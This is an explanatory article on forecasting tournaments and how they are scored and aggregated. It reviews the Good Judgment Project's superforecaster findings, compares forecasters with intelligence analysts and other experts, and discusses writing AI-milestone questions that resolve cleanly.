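# Forecasting tournaments and AI milestones: how accurate superforecasters have been, and how to write AI questions that resolve

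## How forecasting tournaments ask, score and combine predictions

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which many people give probabilities on the same questions and receive scores once the answers are known. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes such contests as a fair way to find out which individuals, teams or algorithms give the more accurate probabilities, and on which topics. The best-known tournament began in 2011 with money from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, and asked about geopolitical events such as clashes at sea, resignations and negotiations. The word "superforecaster" originally referred to the top 2% of one team's volunteers in that tournament. Researchers and websites have since asked for forecasts about artificial intelligence in the same way. *Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) argues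 that organisations without such forecasts can only react to advances in AI after they happen. Skill at forecasting world politics may not carry over to AI, and the evidence on this is hard to interpret without knowing how a tournament works.

### The life of a question

On 1 September 2011 forecasters in the IARPA tournament received a question about the South and East China Seas. Would there be a lethal confrontation involving government forces, meaning one with at least one civilian death, by 31 December? Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report that their best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the rate at which such events had occurred in past four-month periods, and lowered the figure as the weeks went by. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman, whom the South Korean coast guard had caught fishing illegally,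 stabbed one of its officers to death with a shard of glass. The organisers counted this as a yes. (A coast guard officer is not obviously a civilian, so on that wording a strict reader could have objected.)

That question went through the usual stages of wording, first forecasts, updates, resolution and scoring. Resolving a question means declaring its answer, and the resolution criteria are the written rules for doing so. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, a question also has a background section and dates for when it opens, when forecasting closes, and when the organisers expect to know the answer. Staff use only the criteria to resolve the question. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract, because if two careful readers interpret them differently, they are forecasting different events, and one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own.

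Questions come in three main types.

- A yes/no question asks for one probability. "Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?" resolved no.
- A numeric question asks for a whole distribution, that is, how likely the forecaster thinks each possible value. One on the average of new US jobless claims in July 2021 resolved at 395 thousand.
- A date question asks for a distribution over time. One on the next international public health emergency resolved as 23 July 2022, when the World Health Organization declared it.

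Numeric and date questions need a range, and each end may be open or closed. If an end is open, forecasters can put probability on outcomes beyond it, and the question can resolve there. For example, a Metaculus question on the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster resolved as later than its upper bound of 29 March 2022. A date question about a milestone that may never arrive needs an open upper end.

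Since April 2023, Metaculus has distinguished between two kinds of questions that never get an answer. It resolves a question as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question's criteria do not fit them, for instance because a data source changed its method. Forecasters receive no score in either case.

### The scoring rules

The oldest scoring rule still in common use is the Brier score, which Brier (1950) proposed for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, complained that verification systems tempted forecasters to "hedge" by issuing whatever forecast would score well instead of the one they believed.

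For a yes/no question, let p be the probability given to the event, and let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is then

(p − y)²

and lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete certainty in the wrong answer scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier's own version adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, "no" as well as "yes", so for a yes/no question it is exactly twice as large and runs from 0 to 2. The early tournament papers use this doubled form. In the China Seas case the trained teams averaged 1.44 and the untrained individuals 1.31, which is what constant forecasts of about 15% and 19% would have earned. On the 0 to 1 scale those scores are 0.72 and about 0.66. Anyone comparing figures across papers should check the scale first.

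The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. (Some authors flip the sign so that lower is better.) Confident forecasts that turn out wrong are penalized heavily. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. Metaculus uses log scores and limits yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, while Good Judgment Open, another public site, uses Brier scores.

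An invented example shows the two rules at work. Ann gives an event 5% and Ben gives it 20%.

| | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | −3.00 | −0.05 |
| Ben, 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | −1.61 | −0.22 |

The event happens, and Ben wins on both rules. He leads by 0.2625 on the Brier score, whereas Ann would have led by only 0.0375 had nothing happened. She needs seven questions where nothing happens to make up for one where the event occurs, or about eight on the log score. Over many such questions, Ann comes out ahead on the Brier score if fewer than one event in eight happens, and on the log score if fewer than about one in nine does. Between those two rates, Ann leads on the Brier score and Ben leads on the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) make the general point in *Proper scoring rules for estimation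 and forecast evaluation* that two good scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so choosing a rule partly means choosing which mistakes to penalize more heavily.

Numeric questions need a rule that scores whole distributions, usually the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For every possible threshold x, the forecaster's probability that the value will be x or less gets a Brier score, and the CRPS is the integral of those scores over all thresholds. The result is in the units of the question. If the best AI system scores 70 points on a test, a forecaster who put all the probability on 60 gets a CRPS of 10, the size of the miss. One who split the probability evenly between 60 and 80 gets 5, because expressing uncertainty halved the penalty. Metaculus instead applies the log score to the forecaster's probability density at the true value, which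 is the height of the forecast curve at that point.

### Why honesty pays

All three rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A rule that simply awarded people the probability they had put on the correct answer would not be proper, because it would reward them for exaggerating. Metaculus gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will show a six. Under that rule, the honest forecast of about 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5% scores 0.80.

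With the Brier score exaggeration loses. If the true probability is p and the forecaster announces q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast. The second is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p in either direction, so reporting a number above or below p makes the expected score worse. The same holds for the score the forecaster expects, with p as their own belief.

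A forecast normally stands until the forecaster changes it, and the final score is an average over the time the question was open. Someone who held 20% for ten days and 60% for ten more, on an event that then happened, would have a Brier score of 0.40, halfway between 0.64 and 0.16. Many AI questions take the form "will X happen before 2030?", which can resolve yes early but can resolve no only at the end. If the average covered only the days before an early resolution, a forecaster could gain by starting near 100% and coming down later. To prevent this, Metaculus counts the remaining days, up to the scheduled close, as zeros.

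Prizes can also weaken the incentive a proper scoring rule gives people to forecast honestly. A contestant who cares only about finishing first does best by submitting forecasts more extreme than their actual beliefs, because a good score rarely wins in a large field.

### What scores show about skill

Ben scored better than Ann, but her forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. The outcome is four times as likely if Ben's probability was right as if Ann's was, which is modest evidence for his. A single question can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, and its result is very weak evidence of who will do better next time.

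Even 100 questions may not be enough to identify the best forecaster. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) reports simulations of 100-question tournaments in which the true probabilities were known. When one contestant's forecasts were typically off by 10 percentage points and another's by 15, the better forecaster won about three times in four. In a simulation with 300 contestants, whose typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most likely to be around the hundredth most accurate, and the very best never won. The best contestants made nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score, while at least one of the many slightly worse contestants always made errors that happened to improve their score. The effect weakened when even the best contestants made sizeable errors, which is surely more realistic, and Aldous concedes that real forecasters'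 errors are not independent, although the model treats them as if they were. Still, winning a single tournament is weak evidence of skill, and doing well again on new questions is much stronger evidence.

The number of questions also overstates the evidence when their answers are correlated. Metaculus gives less weight to questions in a tournament that are highly correlated with others. This matters a lot for AI. If progress is generally faster than people expect, the typical forecast will err in the same direction on dozens of questions about different tests, and a forecaster who happened to be bullish will look skilled on every one.

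An average score also mixes two abilities. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. Mellers and colleagues split the Brier score into a calibration error, minus a term for discrimination, plus a term that depends only on how often the events occur. (They call discrimination "resolution", which has nothing to do with settling a question.)

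Forecasters can distinguish likely events from unlikely ones and still be poorly calibrated. In a set of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain fell in 7% of the cases where the forecast was below 20%, but in only half of those where it was 80% or above. Those forecasters could tell wet periods from dry ones, but their high probabilities were far too high. A forecaster who always gives the long-run average has the opposite problem. In a smaller example of Brier's, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. Someone who said 30% each time would have been perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts would have been useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. They would score 0.21 on the 0 to 1 scale, worse than the roughly 0.10 for the actual forecasts.

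The third term in the split, which reflects how often events occur, is easy to forget. If only 5% of the events in a tournament happen, a forecaster who answers 5% to every question gets a Brier score below 0.05 with no discrimination. A low score is therefore little evidence of skill unless it is compared with what such a forecaster would have scored on the same questions.

### Combining forecasts

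Tournaments usually report an aggregate forecast, which combines many individual forecasts into one number. The simplest aggregate is the median. Over many questions, it usually scores better than most of the people who contribute to it. On a single yes/no question, everyone above the median scores better than it does if the question resolves yes, and everyone below it does if the question resolves no. But few people are on the right side of the median every time. Someone who is much too high on one question and much too low on the next scores badly on both, while the median avoids the extremes.

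Metaculus weights its median towards recent forecasts, so that forecasts people have stopped updating count for less. It also hides the median for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't influence later ones. More complex methods give extra weight to people with good records, or move the combined forecast further from 50% on the grounds that each person has only part of the evidence. The gain over a median can be small. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus' more complex aggregate had a Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for its weighted median.

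Combining forecasts does not remove an error that everybody shares. Errors cancel when some forecasts are too high and others too low. If nearly all forecasters expect AI to advance more slowly than it does, the median forecast will be too slow as well, and adding more forecasters with the same opinion would not help.

### What counts as an AI milestone

An AI milestone is a stated level of AI capability, use or effect whose arrival can be dated. Capability milestones concern what systems can do, and are most often scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems. Dardaman and Gupta cite a Metaculus question about when an AI will reach the 98th percentile on a Mensa admission test. Adoption milestones concern use and money, such as a company's annual revenue from AI or the share of firms that use it. Harm and policy milestones cover accidents, misuse and government responses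 to them. Dardaman and Gupta give the example of whether the United States will restrict computing capacity before 2050.

The families of questions require forecasters to know different things. A benchmark score depends on technical progress and on whether anyone runs the test and publishes the result. Revenue depends on customers and accounting. Laws depend on legislatures, which are already familiar to geopolitical forecasters.

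## What the Good Judgment Project did and found

In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock published *Expert Political Judgment*, a study of 284 specialists who had made about 29,000 predictions on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war. Some predictions covered up to five years from 1988, on questions such as whether apartheid would end without violence or whether a coup would remove Gorbachev. The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models, or even chance (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*). Tetlock found that "foxes", who drew on many small explanations, did better than "hedgehogs", who relied on one big theory.

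Tetlock and colleagues later objected that the book, often cited as proof that political forecasting is hopeless, reported a study that was never designed to bring out anyone's best performance. Tetlock had promised wary professionals anonymity to get them to take part, so there was no contest and nobody could win or lose in public. The IARPA tournament tested how good forecasts could get when people were competing.

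### The tournament

IARPA ran the tournament from 2011 to 2015 and funded five university-based groups to compete in it. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, both psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, led one of them, the Good Judgment Project. The groups could use any methods, and the group with the lowest Brier score won. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports a total of more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project's forecasts covered over 500 events.

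The project's best aggregate beat the other groups by 40%, and it beat the simple average of the project's control group, whose members worked alone and without training, by 60%. Luckbox's magazine feature *The Superforecasters* reports that IARPA stopped funding the other groups after the second year.

The most detailed published results come from the first two years and 199 questions, which IARPA chose, not the researchers. Would Silvio Berlusconi leave office before 2012? Would Moody's downgrade Greek debt by the end of November 2011? Who would win Taiwan's presidential election? Three quarters were yes/no questions. They stayed open for 102 days on average, though the shortest lasted 2 days and the longest 418. (The 2015 paper gives an average of 109 days for the same 199 questions.)

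The volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests before starting. Their average age was 36, 83% were men, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. They received a flat $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, and the only reward for accuracy was a place on a leaderboard. So the "ordinary" forecasters in these studies were educated people who enjoyed the work enough to do it for very little money.

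Scores in this section use the doubled Brier scale from 0 to 2. The 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions averaged 0.30, whereas spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53. They were on the right side of 50% on three quarters of days. That is clearly better than guessing, which is easy to beat because anyone who reads the news knows that some answers are more likely than others.

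### Training and teamwork

The project also included experiments. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to no training or to one of two modules of about 45 minutes each, one on imagining scenarios and the other on probability. In the probability module, forecasters were taught to start from how often similar events had happened, to average the estimates they could find from polls, models and experts, and to watch for overconfidence.

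The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to join teams of up to 25 whose members shared articles and argued on a website. A further group traded in prediction markets. Probability training helped more than scenario training, which helped more than no training. Teams did better than people who could only see the crowd's forecasts, who in turn did better than people who worked alone without seeing them.

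In the second year the project kept probability training and teams, and dropped scenario training and the crowd display. Mellers and colleagues give these average scores for questions that were open for at least a month:

| Second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
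| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

For people working alone, training cut the score by 8 or 9% in every period. That is a small gain, but the training took only 45 minutes and its effect lasted through a tournament year of eight months or more. Teamwork helped more, especially towards the end of a question, when untrained people scored 0.16 in teams and 0.26 on their own. Within teams, training helped in the middle weeks, but made almost no difference in the first week and none in the last, perhaps because team members picked up from each other much of what the module taught. The measured effect of training is probably too small, because some of the "untrained" people in the second year had taken the scenario module in the first.

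People who were trained or worked in teams still scored better after the researchers controlled for when people made their first forecast and how often they updated it, so forecasting later or more often does not fully explain the benefit.

Training and teamwork had real effects on accuracy, but these were modest compared with the differences between people. Across the 743 forecasters, accuracy had a correlation of 0.17 with training and 0.30 with teamwork, or about 3% and 9% of the variation in accuracy. Intelligence and political knowledge each had a correlation of 0.22. The fox and hedgehog distinction predicted accuracy less well than the book suggests. Forecasters' own answers about which animal they resembled did not significantly predict their accuracy. Scores on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking did, but only weakly, with a correlation of 0.10.

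### Selecting the superforecasters

After the first year, the researchers put the five best performers from each of 12 experimental conditions into five elite teams, 60 people in all. The papers describe this group as the top 2%, although 60 out of 2,246 starters is closer to 3%. Because the researchers selected within conditions, an untrained person working alone could get in with a worse score than someone on a trained team who narrowly missed out.

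In the second year the superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin. Their last-week score of 0.07 is equivalent to putting 81% on the right answer to a yes/no question, while the ordinary teams' score is equivalent to putting 72% on it. The superforecasters were better calibrated than trained people in ordinary teams, but much of their lead came from better distinguishing events that happened from events that did not. The average of their forecasts met the accuracy targets IARPA had set for the fourth year.

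The superforecasters' fine distinctions between probabilities, such as 58% versus 62%, also seem to have made their forecasts more accurate. When researchers rounded the forecasts to the nearest 10%, the superforecasters' scores got significantly worse.

The project randomised training and teamwork, but it did not leave a random half of the top performers in ordinary teams for comparison. The 60 got talented colleagues and a flattering title at the same time, and they worked much harder than everyone else. They made an average of 7.8 predictions per question and answered 95 questions, while members of regular teams made 1.6 predictions per question and answered 61. Nobody can tell from these results how much of the lead came from talent and how much from the new conditions. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged the problem and planned experiments on how superforecasters would have done without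 the label.

### Did the lead last?

People who top any ranking have usually been lucky as well as skilled. Luck does not repeat, so their next results tend to fall back towards the average, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Some of the experts the project consulted expected this to happen to the superforecasters, and Aldous' simulations of tournaments suggest the same.

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), by members of the project, reports that for two years in a row the superforecasters as a group did not regress toward the mean. Some individuals did fall back. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, whereas only around 2% would have kept it if the ranking had been pure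 luck.

The two findings are compatible because the superforecasters' working conditions improved just when their good luck should have faded, which may have hidden some regression to the mean in the group's average. The 2015 paper concludes that superforecasters are partly discovered and partly created.

The evidence from ordinary forecasters is cleaner because it leaves out the elite teams. The researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed, of which the typical person had answered 15. Over the remaining questions, which spanned nearly two years, the two groups' accuracy still differed by more than half a standard deviation on average. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, by Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, describes a growing body of research that also finds forecasting skill to be stable. In the paper's own data, from two seasons of a geopolitical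 tournament, intelligence consistently predicted accuracy.

So a forecaster's record on geopolitical questions predicts their future performance on similar questions. Mellers and colleagues also found that people who did well on one region or type of question tended to do well on others. That is encouraging for using superforecasters on other subjects, though all of those questions were about politics and economics.

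### How far ahead they could see

Forecasting gets easier as a question's deadline approaches. Even so, the superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last week (scores of 0.25 and 0.26 in the table above).

A better-known version of the claim covers all four years. As AI Impacts quotes it, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. In another version, superforecasters at 300 days matched regular forecasters at 60, but only in their ability to separate events from non-events. The two versions measure different things, so they need not conflict, but people often repeat them as if they were the same result. Neither means that superforecasters were accurate at 300 days in absolute terms, because the regular forecasts used for comparison may have been poor.

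Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, publishes a more flattering record. Its *Superforecasters* (2021) compares the company's superforecasters with users of Good Judgment Open, its public website. The public users' average error just before a question resolved was about the same as the superforecasters' error 30 days earlier. Thirty days before resolution, the public users' error was larger than the superforecasters' error at any point up to 300 days before.

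The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in this result. The comparison also favors the superforecasters, because they are a selected group with a proven record, while anyone can join Good Judgment Open, including people who make a casual guess and never come back. The figures are useful evidence that the superforecasters' lead continued after the IARPA tournament ended, but I would not use them to estimate its size.

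### The winning aggregate

The project won the tournament with aggregates of individual forecasts. The researchers gave more weight to people who had been accurate or had put in more effort, and less weight to older forecasts. They then averaged the forecasts as odds and pushed the result away from 50%, which is called extremising.

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 80% corresponds to odds of 4. Leaving the weights aside, n forecasts combine into a single probability P by the formula

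P/(1 − P) = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(a/n)

If the exponent a is 1, this is the geometric mean of the odds. If a is greater than 1, P moves towards 0 or 1, and if a is less than 1, P moves towards 50%. The researchers estimated a from past data. Suppose three people say 60%, 70% and 80%. Their odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 4, and the geometric mean is 2.41, which is a probability of 71%. If a is 2, the odds become 5.8 and the forecast becomes 85%.

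The combined forecast is more extreme than any of the three individual forecasts, which makes sense if each person has different evidence. If all three are relying on the same newspaper article, there is no reason to extremise.

Extremising also makes a forecast worse whenever the crowd is on the wrong side of 50%. If the crowd says 30% and the event happens, an exponent of 2 moves the forecast to 16% and worsens the Brier score from 0.98 to 1.43. This did limited harm to the project's forecasts because its best aggregates were on the right side of 50% in 86% of daily forecasts. On a subject where most people make the same mistake, extremising would increase the error.

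Tetlock and colleagues credit these statistical methods with a 35% improvement over a plain average. They credit recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training, and collaborative work with roughly 10% each. The percentages have different baselines, so they can't be added together. They also don't show whether the statistical methods matter more than the forecasters. Atanasov (2023) cites later work suggesting that a crowd's accuracy may depend more on its members' skill than on how their forecasts are combined.

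### Bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues (2021) later used the data from all four years to study why the project's methods worked. Their model, which INSEAD Knowledge explains for general readers, splits forecasting error into three sources. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is how much a forecaster's probabilities reflect what will happen. Noise is random scatter, as when someone gives 40% to one event and 60% to another that is equally likely.

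The project designed its methods assuming that bias would be the easiest of the three to reduce. Satopää and colleagues found instead that reducing noise consistently contributed to the gains from training, teamwork and elite teams. Even a course that warned people about their biases worked partly by making their forecasts less noisy.

However, making individual forecasters more consistent will do little to correct an error that nearly all of them share, such as expecting AI to progress too slowly.

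### Where the results may not apply

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* notes that the tournament's questions typically resolved within 12 months, so IARPA could check the answers while the programme was still running. The short timeframe also gave participants regular feedback, since they saw new scores whenever a question closed. Someone who forecasts AI in 2035 will wait years to find out whether their approach works.

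Many of the questions also favoured the status quo. *Compromising improves forecasting* gives the example of whether Joseph Kabila would remain president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo through January 2012, which he did. Bashar al-Assad remained president of Syria through the same month, and North Korea did not test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April. There were exceptions, such as Berlusconi's resignation in November 2011. But over a few months most leaders stay in office and most threatened wars do not start, so a forecaster who usually bet against change would have scored respectably.

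This cannot explain the superforecasters' lead, because the researchers compared people on the same questions. But part of the superforecasters' skill may have been knowing how rarely dramatic things happen in three months. In a field where records are broken every few months, expecting little change could make them too cautious, unless they notice that the base rate is different.

The project also had little opportunity to compare people with mechanical forecasts. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the project's researchers had no statistical models for most of the questions and relied on volunteers instead. Many AI benchmarks have an obvious trend line, unlike questions such as whether a president will resign. Forecasters who beat untrained volunteers won't necessarily beat a forecast that simply extends the trend.

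There is much less evidence on longer periods. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders because these happen slowly enough to give forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise had given no advantage at shorter range. So some long-range forecasting is possible, at least on slow-moving subjects. But the study tested experts, not superforecasters, and it does not show whether a lead found over 100 days would last over ten years.

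## Superforecasters compared with domain experts outside AI

The Good Judgment Project tested its volunteers against each other and against rival research teams, but much of superforecasters' fame comes from a comparison with professional intelligence analysts. Good Judgment wrote in 2021 that superforecasters had been over 30% more accurate than US analysts who forecast the same events with access to classified information, and Dardaman and Gupta repeat the claim without the number. The study behind the claim did not test superforecasters separately. The claim matters here because, if amateurs can beat specialists who have classified information, they might also beat AI researchers at forecasting AI.

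### The 30% claim

David Ignatius wrote in a Washington Post column on 1 November 2013 that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts with access to secret data. People who repeat the figure usually cite a later, unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and three colleagues. Goldstein's team compared forecasts on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both work at Good Judgment, point out that fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when the column came out. They do not know what Ignatius had seen, but suggest it may have been the previous year's results.

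The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market on the government's classified network. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens, so a price of $0.60 implies a probability of about 60%. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that the market opened in 2010 and used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. The market received about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and its funding ended in 2020.

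On the other side, the volunteers submitted probabilities, and an algorithm called All Surveys Logit combined them. It was one of the project's weighted and extremised aggregates, and its weights also reflected the volunteers' expertise and psychological test results. The pool contained thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters.

The algorithm had an average Brier score of 0.15, and the analysts' market had 0.23. The volunteers' score was 34.7% lower, but this doesn't mean they were right 34.7% more often.

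### The Arb Research review and the reply

In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the studies they could find on this subject for their consultancy, Arb Research. They argued that the way Goldstein's team combined the forecasts probably explained part of the 34.7% difference. The Good Judgment Project had also run a prediction market for volunteers, which was much more like the analysts' market and did about as well. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Leech and Yagudin put the difference between the two markets at 10%.

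| How the project combined its volunteers' forecasts | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Simple average | Notably worse |
| Prediction market | About 10% better, not statistically significant |
| All Surveys Logit | 34.7% better |

Similar volunteers did worse than the analysts, about as well, or much better, depending on the method. Goldstein's team picked All Surveys Logit after seeing the results, which could have exaggerated its lead, but several of the project's other methods were within 2% of it. The scoring may also have favored All Surveys Logit, because the volunteers who typed in probabilities were ranked by the same daily Brier score that the study used, while traders in both markets earned points by trading.

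The design of a market also affects its accuracy. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) describes an experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, in which researchers randomly assigned people to one of two kinds of market. Markets with an automated trading partner, which always offers a price, were more accurate than markets in which people could trade only with each other.

Nobody has applied an algorithm like All Surveys Logit to the analysts' forecasts, though there is some reason to think it would have helped. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and could convert 2,013 of them from words such as "likely" into numbers. Those forecasts were well calibrated and good at distinguishing events from non-events, but underconfident, meaning that the probabilities were too close to 50%.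 Extremising corrects that kind of error. (The forecasts came from written reports, so the analysts' market may not have had the same problem.)

Leech and Yagudin mistakenly wrote in the first version of their review that superforecasters had beaten the intelligence community in Goldstein's study. Members of the Good Judgment Project had made the same claim in a 2017 paper. A commenter objected that the pool was mostly ordinary volunteers, and Leech and Yagudin corrected the review after Good Judgment confirmed this.

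Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, replying for Good Judgment, accepted that no data directly compare superforecasters with the analysts' market, but they offered an indirect comparison. The following year, the project ran a prediction market for superforecasters only, which was not significantly more or less accurate than All Surveys Logit on the same questions. Since All Surveys Logit had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7%, a superforecaster market might have beaten it too.

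This is a reasonable answer to the objection about aggregation because it compares one market with another. But it combines results from two years with different questions, and failing to find a significant difference does not prove that two methods are equally accurate. It also compares people selected for their accuracy with analysts who were not, so a fairer comparison would have used the best 2% of the analysts.

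The defensible claim is that a well-designed poll of volunteers, including superforecasters, beat a prediction market of analysts by about a third on 139 questions. This is still remarkable because the volunteers had no secret information.

It is less clear that the volunteers beat experts. In a comment on Leech and Yagudin's review, Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on government forecasting, wrote that intelligence analysts specialise, while the tournament's questions covered the whole world. A specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the ruble. Analysts chose which questions to answer, so some probably stuck to their own subjects, and others may have forecast on other subjects as a break.

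### Comparisons in health, development and war

Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. They found surprisingly few studies comparing forecasters with experts. In most of those studies, the experts had goals other than accuracy or were too few to produce a good combined forecast.

The best evidence they found was about infectious disease. One study found that forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. In an unpublished extension, Hypermind, a company that runs prediction markets, used 217 questions to compare experts, experienced forecasters and people who were both. The experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the experts' average, and the experts with forecasting experience did best.

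A 3% lead is very small. If both groups had Brier scores of about 0.2 on 217 independent yes/no questions, and their forecasts typically differed by 10 percentage points, chance alone would often produce a gap of that size. Disease questions are correlated, which makes such a gap even more likely. On the other hand, the experts had all volunteered to make forecasts, so they may have been better at it than their colleagues.

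According to IFP, Metaculus users were more accurate than a panel of experts at predicting how many US COVID-19 cases and deaths there would be by certain dates. An anonymous Metaculus user also gave one of the earliest warnings about the disease, when many public health experts were playing down the risk. That warning is weaker evidence, because with enough users someone will usually have been early. In the comparison on cases and deaths, both groups at least forecast the same quantities, but anybody can extend a trend from published counts.

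Forecasters did worse before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. US intelligence called the risk "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high". Metaculus users didn't put the probability of an invasion above 50% until mid-February, and on 18 February they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv. Secret information surely helped US officials, who could see military preparations that the public could not. But Metaculus users were not all superforecasters, and one war can't show which group is more accurate in general.

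*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes two comparisons over longer periods. In the first, Rhys (2023) paid people for accurate forecasts of how various economic development programmes would turn out after two to nine years. Superforecasters and academics who studied such programmes did not differ significantly in the accuracy of their best guesses. But superforecasters were better at giving ranges that contained the right answer, so they seem to have judged their own uncertainty better than the academics did.

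The second comes from a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, who asked biosecurity experts and futurists how likely various groups were to carry out attacks with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. Each answer was a range, and Clancy added up the probabilities to get 1.23 expected attacks from the low ends, 2.75 from the midpoints and 5.4 from the high ends. One attack took place. Clancy takes this as slight evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. The evidence is very slight, because if the midpoints were right and the attacks were independent, there would still have been roughly a one in four chance of seeing one attack or none. No superforecasters answered the same questions.

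In Tetlock's 2005 book, specialists forecast no better than "dilettantes", a result people also cite as proof that talented generalists match experts. Leech later found that the dilettantes had doctorates too, and were forecasting outside their own areas. Undergraduates did far worse than both groups. The book therefore suggests that narrow specialisation adds little to a strong general education in the subject, not that amateurs are as good as experts.

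### What distorts the comparisons

Researchers often make the mistake of comparing a pooled forecast with individual experts' forecasts. Suppose the true probability of an event is 30%, and 25 equally skilled people each have an even chance of saying 10% or 50%, independently of one another. Each person has an expected Brier score of 0.25, of which 0.21 is unavoidable. The average of their forecasts has an expected score of about 0.212, which is 15% better. A study that pools the forecasters but scores the experts one by one will therefore find this kind of advantage even if the forecasters are no more skilled than the experts.

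The two groups also differed in time and incentives. The project's volunteers were competing for a place on a leaderboard, while the analysts forecast for points alongside their jobs. Superforecasters also updated their forecasts unusually often, which gave them an advantage over people who hadn't looked at a question for months.

Many experts aren't used to giving probabilities. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) asked readers to assign probabilities to statements in 41 intelligence reports on more than 30 regions. The analysts' prediction market was more accurate than the probabilities readers assigned to the reports. Intelligence professionals had produced both sets of forecasts, so the study is evidence that the format of a forecast can affect its measured accuracy.

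Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, doubted even that. The five readers' average Brier scores for the same reports ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 and correlated at 0.98 with the scores for their own forecasts. The study may therefore have measured the readers' forecasting skill rather than the reports' accuracy. Mandel added that analysts who join a market have chosen to make numerical forecasts and may be unusually good at it, while those who write reports are under much more pressure to justify what they say.

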